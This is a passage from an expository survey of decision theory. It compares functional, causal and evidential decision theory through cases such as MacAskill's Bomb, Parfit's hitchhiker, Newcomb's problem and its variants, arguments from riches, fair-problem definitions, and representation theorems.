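Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, rejects the principle itself. He judges a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. By that standard, an agent who takes Left and burns still made a good choice, like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. In game-theoretic terms, FDT requires a strategy to be the best overall, while CDT also requires it to be the best from every point the agent might reach.

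MacAskill thinks that earlier probabilities are a bad guide once the agent has learned something. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and likes hummus more. Her earlier probabilities favor avocado, but she should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that one should use the earlier probabilities to compare policies, and "have whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "have avocado whatever happens". So his standard usually leads to the same choice as ordinary learning. The choices differ only when what the agent would do after one observation affects her prospects in some other situation, as it does when a predictor is involved.

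The comparison with the gambler is less convincing because a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could leave without paying.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Guaranteed Payoffs has an awkward consequence in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him. Suppose his price is $1,000, he is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and he can't force her to pay. He has taken her to the city, and she is now standing at a cash machine.

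The traveller has no uncertainty left. Paying costs her $1,000 and walking away costs nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying, and CDT and EDT also recommend walking away. But a driver who foresaw that would have left her in the desert. If the driver is right 99% of the time and death is again as bad as losing $10 million, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $100,990 and a policy of not paying has an expected cost of $9,900,000, so FDT recommends paying. Anyone who thinks she would be rational to pay has to give up Guaranteed Payoffs or allow exceptions to it.

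MacAskill can reply that paying is an irrational act that comes from a good disposition. He can also question the verdict that the traveller should pay. She owes the driver her life, and many readers will think she should pay out of gratitude or honesty, which the payoffs leave out. A cleaner version would have her shred the $1,000, which would benefit nobody. If people no longer thought she should give up the money, the original case would be weak evidence about decision procedures.

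The two cases also differ in a way that could justify treating them differently. The traveller is alive because she is someone who pays, so her policy has already benefited her, whereas the agent in Bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left. Her policy was supposed to save her $100, but because of an extremely rare prediction error it is about to kill her.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

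Some defenders of FDT reply that the agent may be the predictor's simulation rather than a real person facing a real bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty box on the left, she takes it, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. A real agent who finds a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and she can take Right without affecting any prediction. Updateless choice recommends Right in this version, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

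Now suppose the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note. The agent then can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she wants the best result for the real agent, and works out the effects of her present choice as CDT would:

- If she expects to take Right, then the simulated agent and the real one both read the note, and she has an even chance of being either. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she isn't. On average that is nearly $5 million worse than taking Right.
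- If she expects to take Left, the real agent almost never reads such a note. She is almost certainly the simulation, and she should take Left.

So the possibility that she is a simulation supports taking Left only if she already expects to take it. An updateless agent avoids this circularity by choosing one policy for both copies, but the dispute is about whether agents should choose that way.

The argument also requires her to care about the real agent. The same commenter observed that if she cares only about herself, she will reason that her choice has no consequences for her if she is simulated, since the simulation will end anyway, but could kill her if she is real. She therefore takes Right. The commenter thought this was a problem for applying updateless choice to humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but not for designing an AI, since there seems to be no reason to give it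 such values.

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, changes the case so that this reply no longer works. In his version, Bomb*, the boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. The predictor may have used any method, so she needn't suspect that she is a simulation. Right contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left, as long as the prediction depends on her algorithm.

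Because of that last condition, FDT's answer depends on how the predictor works, as it does in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent would burn to death if the predictor had run a simulation, but would take Right if the predictor had read a gene that always matched the simulation's output. This violates a principle that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which says that if two methods of prediction always give the same forecasts, it shouldn't matter to the agent which one the predictor used.

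### A situation that almost never arises

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that Left is correct. If your decision theory makes you someone who takes Left, you will almost never find a bomb there. Out of a trillion trillion such people, all but about one keep their lives and their $100. The post quotes a comparison with air travel. When a plane crashes, we don't call the passengers foolish for boarding, because we judge their decision by what they knew at the time.

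But the passengers boarded before anyone knew about the crash, whereas the agent in Bomb is like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and can still go home. The comparison supports adopting the policy while the bomb is only a remote possibility, but it doesn't show why she should keep to it once she knows the bomb is there.

One commenter on the *Defense* thought the two sides were interpreting the problem differently. On the updateless reading, describing a case doesn't guarantee that the situation is real. The question is what an algorithm would return if it received certain observations, and the answer helps determine whether anyone ever makes those observations. Most readers instead assume that the agent really is facing a bomb. Another commenter asked what the thought experiment could be about if the scenario isn't supposed to be real.

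Schwarz had a similar exchange about blackmail. A forum user had argued that a person who refuses to pay a blackmailer is probably only a hypothetical version of herself, whom the blackmailer considered before deciding not to make the threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. Schwarz's position seems more natural for MacAskill's case, because MacAskill stipulates that there is a bomb. A reader who treats the bomb as a remote possibility is answering a question about policies, which MacAskill didn't ask.

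### A rational act and a disposition worth having

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in 2018. This was before MacAskill's post, so he wasn't discussing Bomb, but his main example has the same structure. In it, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and avoiding that "isn't on the table".

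He grants that it would be better to be someone who refuses, just as a two-boxer can grant that it pays to be a one-boxer. But he objects that the advantages of a disposition don't make the act that comes from it rational. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

MacAskill makes the same separation more systematic. In what he calls global expected utility theory, one can apply CDT to acts, dispositions, rules or anything else, each by its own effects. Taking Right is then the rational act, though a disposition to take Left may have been the best one to have when the predictor was alive. Demski thinks these distinctions don't answer the argument for FDT. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. A theory fails to bring these together if an act is irrational under it but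 the disposition that produces the act is good.

Another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, makes it harder to defend FDT even as a disposition worth having. A man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather have a miserable life than none, so FDT recommends that he have a child. But he already exists because of his father's disposition, not his own, so following FDT makes his life worse without benefiting him.

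A commenter objected that the example is incoherent if the father is certain to choose as the son does, since every earlier father would have needed the same reason and the chain has to start somewhere. Schwarz answered that he had meant the connection to be reliable but imperfect, as in the blackmail case.

### FDT as keeping a commitment

Schmied's post is part of *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a 2026 sequence meant to get past this disagreement. The first step is to stop treating FDT as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance not to pay blackmailers who predict your behaviour, you should. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He argues that this commitment is good by definition, and that someone who makes it will act as FDT recommends.

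On this reading, the traveller at the cash machine can agree that paying is irrational and pay anyway, because she is keeping a commitment that saved her life. In Bomb*, the committed agent weeps, reaches for Right, finds that she can't betray her past self, and takes Left. Schmied admits that this still seems strange but hopes it makes her choice easier to imagine. He says it is an empirical question whether a real person could keep such a commitment when doing so would kill her. He points out that people do keep smaller commitments, such as getting up early because they decided to the night before.

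The commitment is less obviously good than Schmied suggests. It is good to have made the best commitment, but someone who makes it now has to know which earlier point of view to use and what would have followed from each alternative, details Schmied leaves to further research. She also has to be confident that this is the right way to think about decisions. A commenter on the post argued that nobody can be sure enough of a decision theory to take Left. MacAskill's suggestion that people hedge between theories supports this. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, Left is better than Right by $100 according to FDT and worse by $9,999,900 according to CDT, so a hedger should take Left only if she is more than 99.999% confident in FDT. The same kind of hedging favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which could explain why someone who likes FDT's answer there still recoils from its answer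 in the bomb case.

In the comments on Schmied's post, Wei Dai, an originator of updateless decision theory, objected to giving up the word "rational". He wanted to rule out a more elegant account, on which people simply do what is rational at all times, before conceding that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. Another reader, Kenny, thought nothing was left to explain, because the best algorithm to adopt needn't return the rational act, just as the moral rules that would do the most good can require an act that does less good than some alternative. Schmied disagreed, because defenders of FDT make the stronger claim that the act the algorithm returns is itself correct, and he thinks they are right.

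### What the agent would have to be

Schmied defends that stronger claim in the sequence's second post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. A commitment can affect only those predictions that come after it. Imagine an AI that somebody creates and blackmails immediately, before it has had a chance to commit itself to anything. FDT recommends that it refuse to pay, but it has no earlier commitment to keep, and refusing will only make things worse for it. The post argues that FDT's advice makes sense here only if we accept something unusual about reality or about the agent, and describes three possibilities:

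- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing here the agent avoids blackmail in those.
- There is only one reality, but refusing makes it the case that the blackmail never happened.
- The agent is, or might be, an abstract computation, and what that computation returns determines what happens in the physical world.

The third possibility fits Garrabrant's remark in the 2021 exchange, quoted in the post, that the heart of FDT is the thought "I am an algorithm" rather than "I am a physical object". The post criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting their theory as if it needed no such assumption. It also quotes Soares's concession to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" is a valid objection to his actual position, though "you violate guaranteed payoffs" is not. If Soares is right, the bomb case can't refute FDT unless a critic also shows that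 the agent is not the kind of thing Soares takes her to be.

One commenter denied that FDT needs any metaphysics, arguing that a person could have ordinary beliefs about reality and hold that an act is good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. That position is consistent, but it gives the agent in front of the bomb no reason to care about the strategy's success in situations she knows she isn't in. Schmied made a similar reply about the newly created AI. He also considered whether an agent might just care about what happens in unreal situations, and doubted that anyone could do so without believing at some level that they were real.

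Wei Dai agreed that FDT's presentation had played down the issue. He had introduced updateless decision theory as a theory for a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and had explicitly suggested that all such structures might exist. The sequence then argues that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. DiGiovanni would approve of this order, since he wants to use an account of what a decision-maker is to help settle the cases, not the other way round. But few people are more confident that they are abstract computations than that they shouldn't take a box containing a bomb.

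### How disputes over cases end

Defenders of FDT have responded to the bomb case much as defenders of EDT and CDT responded to their own problem cases. Many begin by redescribing the case, as the tickle defence did for the smoking lesion, Joyce did for Egan's button, and the suggestion that the agent is a simulation does for Bomb. This is a fair reply when the original description left out something that affects the calculation, but it rarely ends the dispute, because the critic can fill the gap and try again. Schwarz did so with a gene that causes an overwhelming desire to smoke, and Schmied did so with Bomb*, although he was trying to help FDT's defenders.

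A defender can also *accept the odd answer*, as the *Defense* does with Left and as two-boxers do when they leave with $1,000. This is always possible, but a defender who does it will find it harder to use cases against rival theories. Levinstein and Soares called EDT fatally flawed partly because it has a homeowner pay $1,000 to a blackmailer for nothing. Someone who then accepts that an agent should burn to death to avoid paying $100 can't reject EDT merely because its advice looks absurd. She needs a reason why absurd-looking advice counts against EDT but not against FDT. Demski's standard, which judges policies by their value beforehand, provides one, but a critic who rejects FDT will probably reject that standard too.

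*Revising the procedure* has the best record of producing new theories. CDT began as a response to a verdict on Newcomb's problem, and Wedgwood's theory began as a response to Egan. One could revise FDT by letting the agent update on what she sees while still identifying her with her algorithm. She would then one-box when the box is opaque and take Right in Bomb, but she would not pay the driver. To make her both pay the driver and take Right, one could have her keep to a policy only if having it has made her better off. But a good predictor would expect her to take Right on seeing a bomb, so he would put one in Left, and she would nearly always lose $100. Blackmailers would also threaten her, knowing that she would give in. The revised theory fits the verdicts but loses some of the gains that made FDT attractive.

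Finally, *the question can be split in two*. Cantwell defended CDT against Egan by distinguishing rational decision making from rational acts, and MacAskill and Schwarz distinguish the rational act from the disposition worth having. This comes closest to settling the dispute over Bomb, because people on both sides can accept both rows of the table at the start of this section and agree about what each row measures. An engineer choosing a program before the prediction can weight the death by its probability of 10⁻²⁴ and ignore it, but that number can't be used to dismiss the death when the question is what the agent should do once she sees the bomb. The split satisfies only those who think these are separate questions, and Demski and Wei Dai want a single theory that answers both.

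## Judging procedures by their payoffs

People can agree on every figure in the bomb case and still give opposite verdicts. One response is to set the verdicts aside and compare which procedure gets the best results across the cases. Yudkowsky and Soares measure an agent by "utility achieved", meaning how much we would expect her to get on average if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. By that measure, EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and worse in the smoking lesion. An agent who followed EDT in the first case and CDT in the second would do better overall than one who always followed either theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a reason to doubt both. They offer FDT as a single rule that gets the better result in each case.

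### The argument from riches

This way of arguing is older than FDT. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, in Lewis's phrase, "Why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
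3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore, CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Two-boxers accept the first two claims but ask what "does better" means in the third. Suppose 1,000 people one-box, 1,000 two-box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Average winnings | Average if they had all chosen the other way, with the boxes as they were |
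|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxers | $11,000 | $10,000 |

The one-boxers are ahead by $979,000 if we compare the two groups, but two-boxing is better by $1,000 for all 2,000 people if we compare what each person got with what she would have got by choosing otherwise. Both calculations are correct, so we can't decide from the figures which comparison to use.

Schwarz defends the second comparison in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*. A one-boxer who left with a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so getting the million was no great achievement. Nearly every two-boxer had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better given what is in the box, but thinks this is irrelevant. He complains that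 causal decision theorists "just intuit" that it matters what would happen if one acted otherwise. Schwarz answers that evidential decision theorists also rely only on an intuition, and that theirs costs them a guaranteed $1,000.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells looks for a version of the argument that doesn't assume its conclusion. If we define a rational choice as the one with the highest expected return, and calculate that return as EDT does, we have assumed EDT. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

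Wells rejects that explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people happen to one-box and everyone else two-boxes. The one-boxers get rich because of their eyes, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they have the kind of brain the predictor rewards.

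However, riches are sometimes good evidence of rationality. Suppose that a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and you can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. On average, people who buy it lose $2,000 and people who take it for free gain $1,000. We can blame the buyers' losses on their choices, because the coin gave everybody the same chances. Wells concludes that an argument from riches works only if the people we compare had an equal opportunity to get rich.

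A one-boxer can reply that eye colour has nothing to do with how people choose, whereas the predictor scans the brain to find out what the agent will do. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

### Which problems are fair?

Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward irrationality. A decision procedure that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet usually does badly. It would do very well if a predictor gave money to exactly those agents who use it, but that wouldn't be a reason to choose alphabetically.

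They think the complaint fails against one-boxing. We already know from other dilemmas that the alphabetical rule is a bad one, so we can discount its one success. But when the dispute is over whether a new theory's one-boxing is rational, calling it irrational assumes the answer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the complaint misdescribes the predictor, who pays people for being likely to one-box, whether or not that is rational. In his view, someone who judges acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this case.

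Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the comparison to *fair* problems to separate Newcomb's problem from the alphabet case. In a fair problem, the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how she decides. According to the online reference page *fair problem class*, offering $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but offering it only to those who choose X *because* it comes earlier in the alphabet is unfair, since someone who chooses X for the money gets nothing.

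The restriction excludes some cases that everybody wants to exclude. Schwarz imagines a dinner where known CDT supporters choose from a five-star menu, while known EDT supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Greene mentions a demon who kills anyone using CDT. Greene compares counting these deaths against CDT to rejecting a flu treatment because somebody poisoned all the patients who received it.

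Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor responds only to what she thinks the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares write that to get the money, an agent need only "predictably take one box". A two-boxer will answer that her choice comes too late to affect the prediction.

Some cases are on the border between fair and unfair. Suppose a host puts a million dollars in the opaque box for anyone who has published a defence of EDT. This is unfair, because a defender of EDT gets the million even if the tickle defence leads her to two-box. Now suppose the host uses the same publications to predict who will one-box, and puts the million in the box only for them. This problem seems fair, although almost the same people get the money and each faces the same boxes as before.

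Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem relies on a disputed notion of dependence. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If the relevant dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers get more in many fair problems, though not all. He thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

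### Greene's imagined experiments

Greene proposes that decision theorists work more like scientists testing a medicine. They would first ask which theories are effective under suitable conditions, and only then look for the principles behind that success. He calls theories justified this way "success-first".

He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better than that. Schelling thought that if some rule is needed to beat chance, the best rule anyone can find is a rational one, whatever its rationale. His argument is persuasive partly because everybody agrees how to score the game.

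An experiment varies one thing and holds other things fixed, and Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. An experimenter could vary the *act* by waiting until the boxes are ready and then tossing a coin to tell each participant what to take. Those told to take both would get $1,000 more on average. The experimenter could instead vary the *theory* by assigning each participant a decision theory before the predictor arrives. Those assigned a theory that recommends one-boxing would then do far better. The results would be the same if the boxes were transparent, so Greene holds that a successful theory would recommend one-boxing in both versions. EDT recommends it only in the opaque version.

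He thinks a person's false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep her from her goals, but he finds it odd to think that her rationality could too. He therefore varies the theory and sets three conditions for the experiment: the agent's beliefs are accurate, she can think for as long as she needs, and the rewards do not essentially refer to the theory she uses. Without the first condition, the predictor might be less accurate than the agent believes, and we couldn't conclude who would get rich.

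These experiments clearly favour smoking in the smoking lesion. Changing someone's decision theory has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so if she follows a theory that rules out smoking, she loses the pleasure of smoking and gains nothing. The experiments also favour buying Ahmed's coin in Death in Damascus, because half of the people who buy it live and nearly everybody else dies.

Finding a theory that always does well has been harder. Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" keep to plans they have made, but someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her has made no plan, so she two-boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. On the causal version of this theory, whether to bind oneself to one-boxing depends on the chance that the prediction is still to come, and it is unclear what probability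 an agent with no evidence should assign to that. Greene finds neither theory satisfactory and suggests that FDT might avoid the second problem.

He also limits what his experiments can show. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, nothing about the agent could have influenced the prediction. An experiment on such a case would test whatever process produces agents, not how well agents decide. FDT has no such exception, since it doesn't require the agent's influence to come before the prediction.

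Greene's distinction makes the disagreement much clearer but doesn't resolve it. His experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of each case, so the results can't surprise either side. A causal decision theorist can agree about how both experiments would turn out and still say that only the first is about which act is rational.

### When EDT's followers end up poorer

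Evidential decision theorists have used the argument from riches the most, but Arntzenius describes a case in which it counts against them. Mary must choose one of two bets on each of a long series of baseball games between the Red Sox and the Yankees, who win 90% of the time.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game, and betting on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she is going to win it. If she hears that she will win, EDT values a bet on the Yankees at $1 and a bet on the Red Sox at $2. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −$2 and −$1. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose about $70 over 100 games. A follower of CDT who ignores the announcements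 bets on the Yankees and can expect to make $70. (Arntzenius assumes that this person has no opinion about how he will bet. Otherwise, the announcement would tell him something about who is going to win the game.)

Ahmed replies, as Schwarz reports it, that a result is foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once Mary knows that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox has the higher return. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a decision by its expected payoff according to EDT, so the argument now assumes EDT. But Mary has an excuse, because she hears bad news before 90% of her bets, while the follower of CDT hears it before only 10% of his. Two-boxers who blame their poverty on what was in the box should probably accept a similar excuse from her. Wells, who sides with the two-boxers, also thinks that Arntzenius's argument is subtly unsound.

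Wells has his own case against EDT, in which everyone has the same chances. A fair coin again determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can again buy it for $3,000 or take it for nothing. This time a predictor has forecast which she will do, and has set a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for nothing, the light is on.
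- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether the light is on.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

Under CDT she looks and then takes the box for nothing, because buying it never changes what is inside. She gains an average of $1,000. Under EDT, if the predictor is perfect and she sees the light on, buying the box would prove that it holds the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000 and taking it for nothing is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking it for nothing is worth −$4,000. So she would buy the box whatever she saw, and lose an average of $2,000. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for nothing, and loses an average of $1,000.

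Ahmed objects that the two agents are not in the same position when they decide whether to look, because they expect to make different choices later. Weatherson points out that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a committed one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full and a committed two-boxer expects it to be empty. If Ahmed's objection successfully defends EDT here, it also defeats his argument against CDT.

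Weatherson avoids the objection with a different game. A player sees a fair coin land and calls "up" or "down". A demon who has already predicted her strategy hears the call and guesses how the coin landed. If the call tells him nothing, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads, she calls "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Coin lands heads, she calls "down" | 0 | 0 |
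| Coin lands tails, she calls "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Coin lands tails, she calls "down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", which gives her 44 because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly. "Up" would give her an average of 34. But if she calls "down" after tails, the demon can infer from "up" that the coin landed heads. She then gets only 40 after heads, and her overall average is 42. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after both heads and tails. The demon then can't infer from her call how the coin landed, and her overall average is 127.

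Reducing the 400 to 50 lowers the average for Gallow's theory to 39.5, so EDT does better, although neither theory's recommendations change. The changed payoff can occur only after heads, when the theories agree. Weatherson therefore doesn't think the original game refutes EDT. He thinks that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some case. He makes an exception for theories like FDT, whose defenders openly want agents to follow the plan that would have been best to adopt from the start.

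### The second half of *Newcomb University*

A theory's supporters can also find its results hard to accept when the same problem is set in a different story. In *Newcomb University*, the outlets that shock only the experts have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shocks and plays a pleasant tune when touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet makes, so Professor Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time.

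The visitor then meets Professor Evidentia, who takes out a stun gun and prepares to shock her for her own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would give the shock. If it predicted that Evidentia would not, it gave the visitor 20 shocks at the time.

| Visitor's total shocks | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia shocks her | 1 | 21 |
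| Evidentia refrains | 0 | 20 |

The visitor remembers whether she received any shocks last week and tries to tell Evidentia, who puts her fingers in her ears and sings. Either answer would convince Evidentia that another shock was pointless, so she would refrain, and the device would probably have predicted that.

People who meet a professor like Evidentia receive about one shock each, compared with about 20 for people who meet a kinder professor. So a reader who thinks Causey is irrational because he keeps getting shocked has the same kind of reason to approve of Evidentia. An updateless professor would not need to cover her ears, because she would shock a visitor even if he had just told her that nothing happened last week.

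At the end, the visitor calls both professors irrational, and they ask her which decision rule implies this. Elga explains in a note that he isn't looking for such a rule. He thinks the two situations differ only in "window dressing", which misleads our intuitions about at least one of them. He concludes that a full defense of either theory must also explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. One possible explanation is that readers don't quite believe the story and suspect that the outlets and the device are ordinary. If the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, stopping would be rational under both CDT and EDT.

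### Is there a neutral score?

To say that one procedure outperforms another, we have to compare agents who faced the same choice. Schwarz argues that each side has its own view of what makes two choices the same, and that arguments from riches therefore always beg the question. The three views he discusses give different winners:

| Two people face the same choice if | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
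|---|---|---|
| everything outside their control is the same | Two-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| they have the same information when they choose | One-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| the same general description fits both, whatever they see in the boxes | One-boxers do better | One-boxers do better |

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT. Schwarz prefers the CDT row but admits that he can't justify this preference without assuming what his opponents deny. He thinks his opponents have the same problem.

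Caspar Oesterheld similarly objects that there is no agreed measure of which theory does better, even in a single problem, and he suspects that finding one would be as hard as settling decision theory itself. Testing the theories in a tournament of every known dilemma would not help much, because somebody would have to decide how often each dilemma came up and whether to score the agents before or after the predictions.

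Sylvester Kollin's version of the objection concerns what counts as the agent. A theory that treated everyone with the same genes as a single agent would recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, and its supporters could claim that it outperforms CDT. But it gets this result only by treating the two prisoners as one agent. Kollin thinks comparisons between FDT and CDT have the same fault, because FDT identifies the agent with an algorithm and CDT doesn't. One could answer that the genetic theory is mistaken because identical twins often choose differently, while two copies of a program do not. Kollin accepts this as a reason to prefer algorithms to genes. But that reason depends on who will choose alike, not on who ends up with more money.

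In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) extend the objection beyond decision theory to rules for forming beliefs. They argue that "winning" gives very little guidance however we define it. If it means avoiding choices that are certain to leave us worse off, many incompatible ways of choosing meet that standard. If it means doing what has worked before, we need some reason to think that whatever made it work is still present, and past success alone doesn't give us one. They conclude that we also have to rely on principles we accept for their own sake, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

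The objection doesn't rule out criticising a theory by its own standard. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay not to look. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an EDT agent who doesn't look expects $900,000. She knows that if she looks, she will two-box whatever she sees, so she expects only $101,000 from looking. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid free information. This can be troubling even without a neutral score, because she is protecting herself from her own later use of EDT. Defenders of EDT can still say that it is sensible to pay when information would change her choice in this way.

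### Scores for a designer

An engineer choosing a program for a machine can avoid much of this dispute if she releases the program before any predictor studies it, because CDT and EDT then give the same expected payoff for each program. These are the average results of three programs in cases with the usual payoffs, assuming that FDT chooses whole policies, the predictor in the box cases is 99% accurate, and one house in a hundred has termites.

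| | CDT program | EDT program | FDT program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

Someone who expects only these cases should install the FDT program, whatever she thinks about rational choice. She doesn't have to decide what each act would have been worth to an agent already facing the boxes.

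She also has no reason to leave out unfair problems, such as Schwarz's world in which somebody is set on punishing FDT agents. Suppose the machine will meet only transparent boxes and a vandal who does $2 million of damage to any machine running FDT. The FDT program earns $979,010 more than the EDT program each time it meets the boxes, so it is the better choice only if the vandal turns up less than about half as often as the boxes. The engineer has to count the vandal's damage because she pays for it, even if a philosopher can reasonably call the vandal irrelevant to rationality.

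She can allow for limited computing power in the same way. Greene suggests comparing theories for agents with limited abilities by specifying a set of problems, what the agent can compute and how long it has, and then seeing which theory has the best weighted average. A simple rule could beat a more sophisticated one that runs out of time.

CDT and EDT stop agreeing if the predictor fills the opaque box before she writes the program. CDT then favours a program that two-boxes, while EDT still favours one that one-boxes, provided the prediction is good evidence about which program she will write.

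## Axioms, exploitation arguments and theorems

Payoff comparisons don't settle the dispute because each side has a different view of which agents to compare. Some decision theorists have therefore turned to proofs. They start from axioms that seem hard to deny, show that somebody could take money from anyone who follows a certain procedure, or prove something about a whole class of procedures or problems. A proof covers cases that nobody has invented yet, which no collection of verdicts can do. But its conclusion is only as well supported as its premises, and people judge those premises much as they judge cases.

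### What a representation theorem proves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Results like this are called representation theorems, because they show that numbers can represent her preferences. One common version has four axioms:

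- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: suppose she prefers gamble *p* to gamble *q*. Then she also prefers a chance λ of *p*, with some third gamble *r* otherwise, to the same chance of *q* with *r* otherwise.

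The proof constructs utilities from an agent's preferences. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good to her as a gamble with some chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise, and that chance is the outcome's utility. If a holiday is as good to her as a 90% chance of the best outcome, and a bicycle as good as a 40% chance, their utilities are 0.9 and 0.4. By independence, replacing each prize in a larger gamble with its matching gamble doesn't change how much she likes the larger gamble. An even chance of the holiday or the bicycle is therefore as good to her as a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% chance of the best outcome, so its expected utility is 0.65. Every gamble reduces to one such number, and she prefers the gamble with the higher number.

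Savage's 1954 theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, without assuming that she knows the probabilities. Savage replaced the independence axiom with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts would have the same result in some state of the world, that result should not affect which act she prefers.

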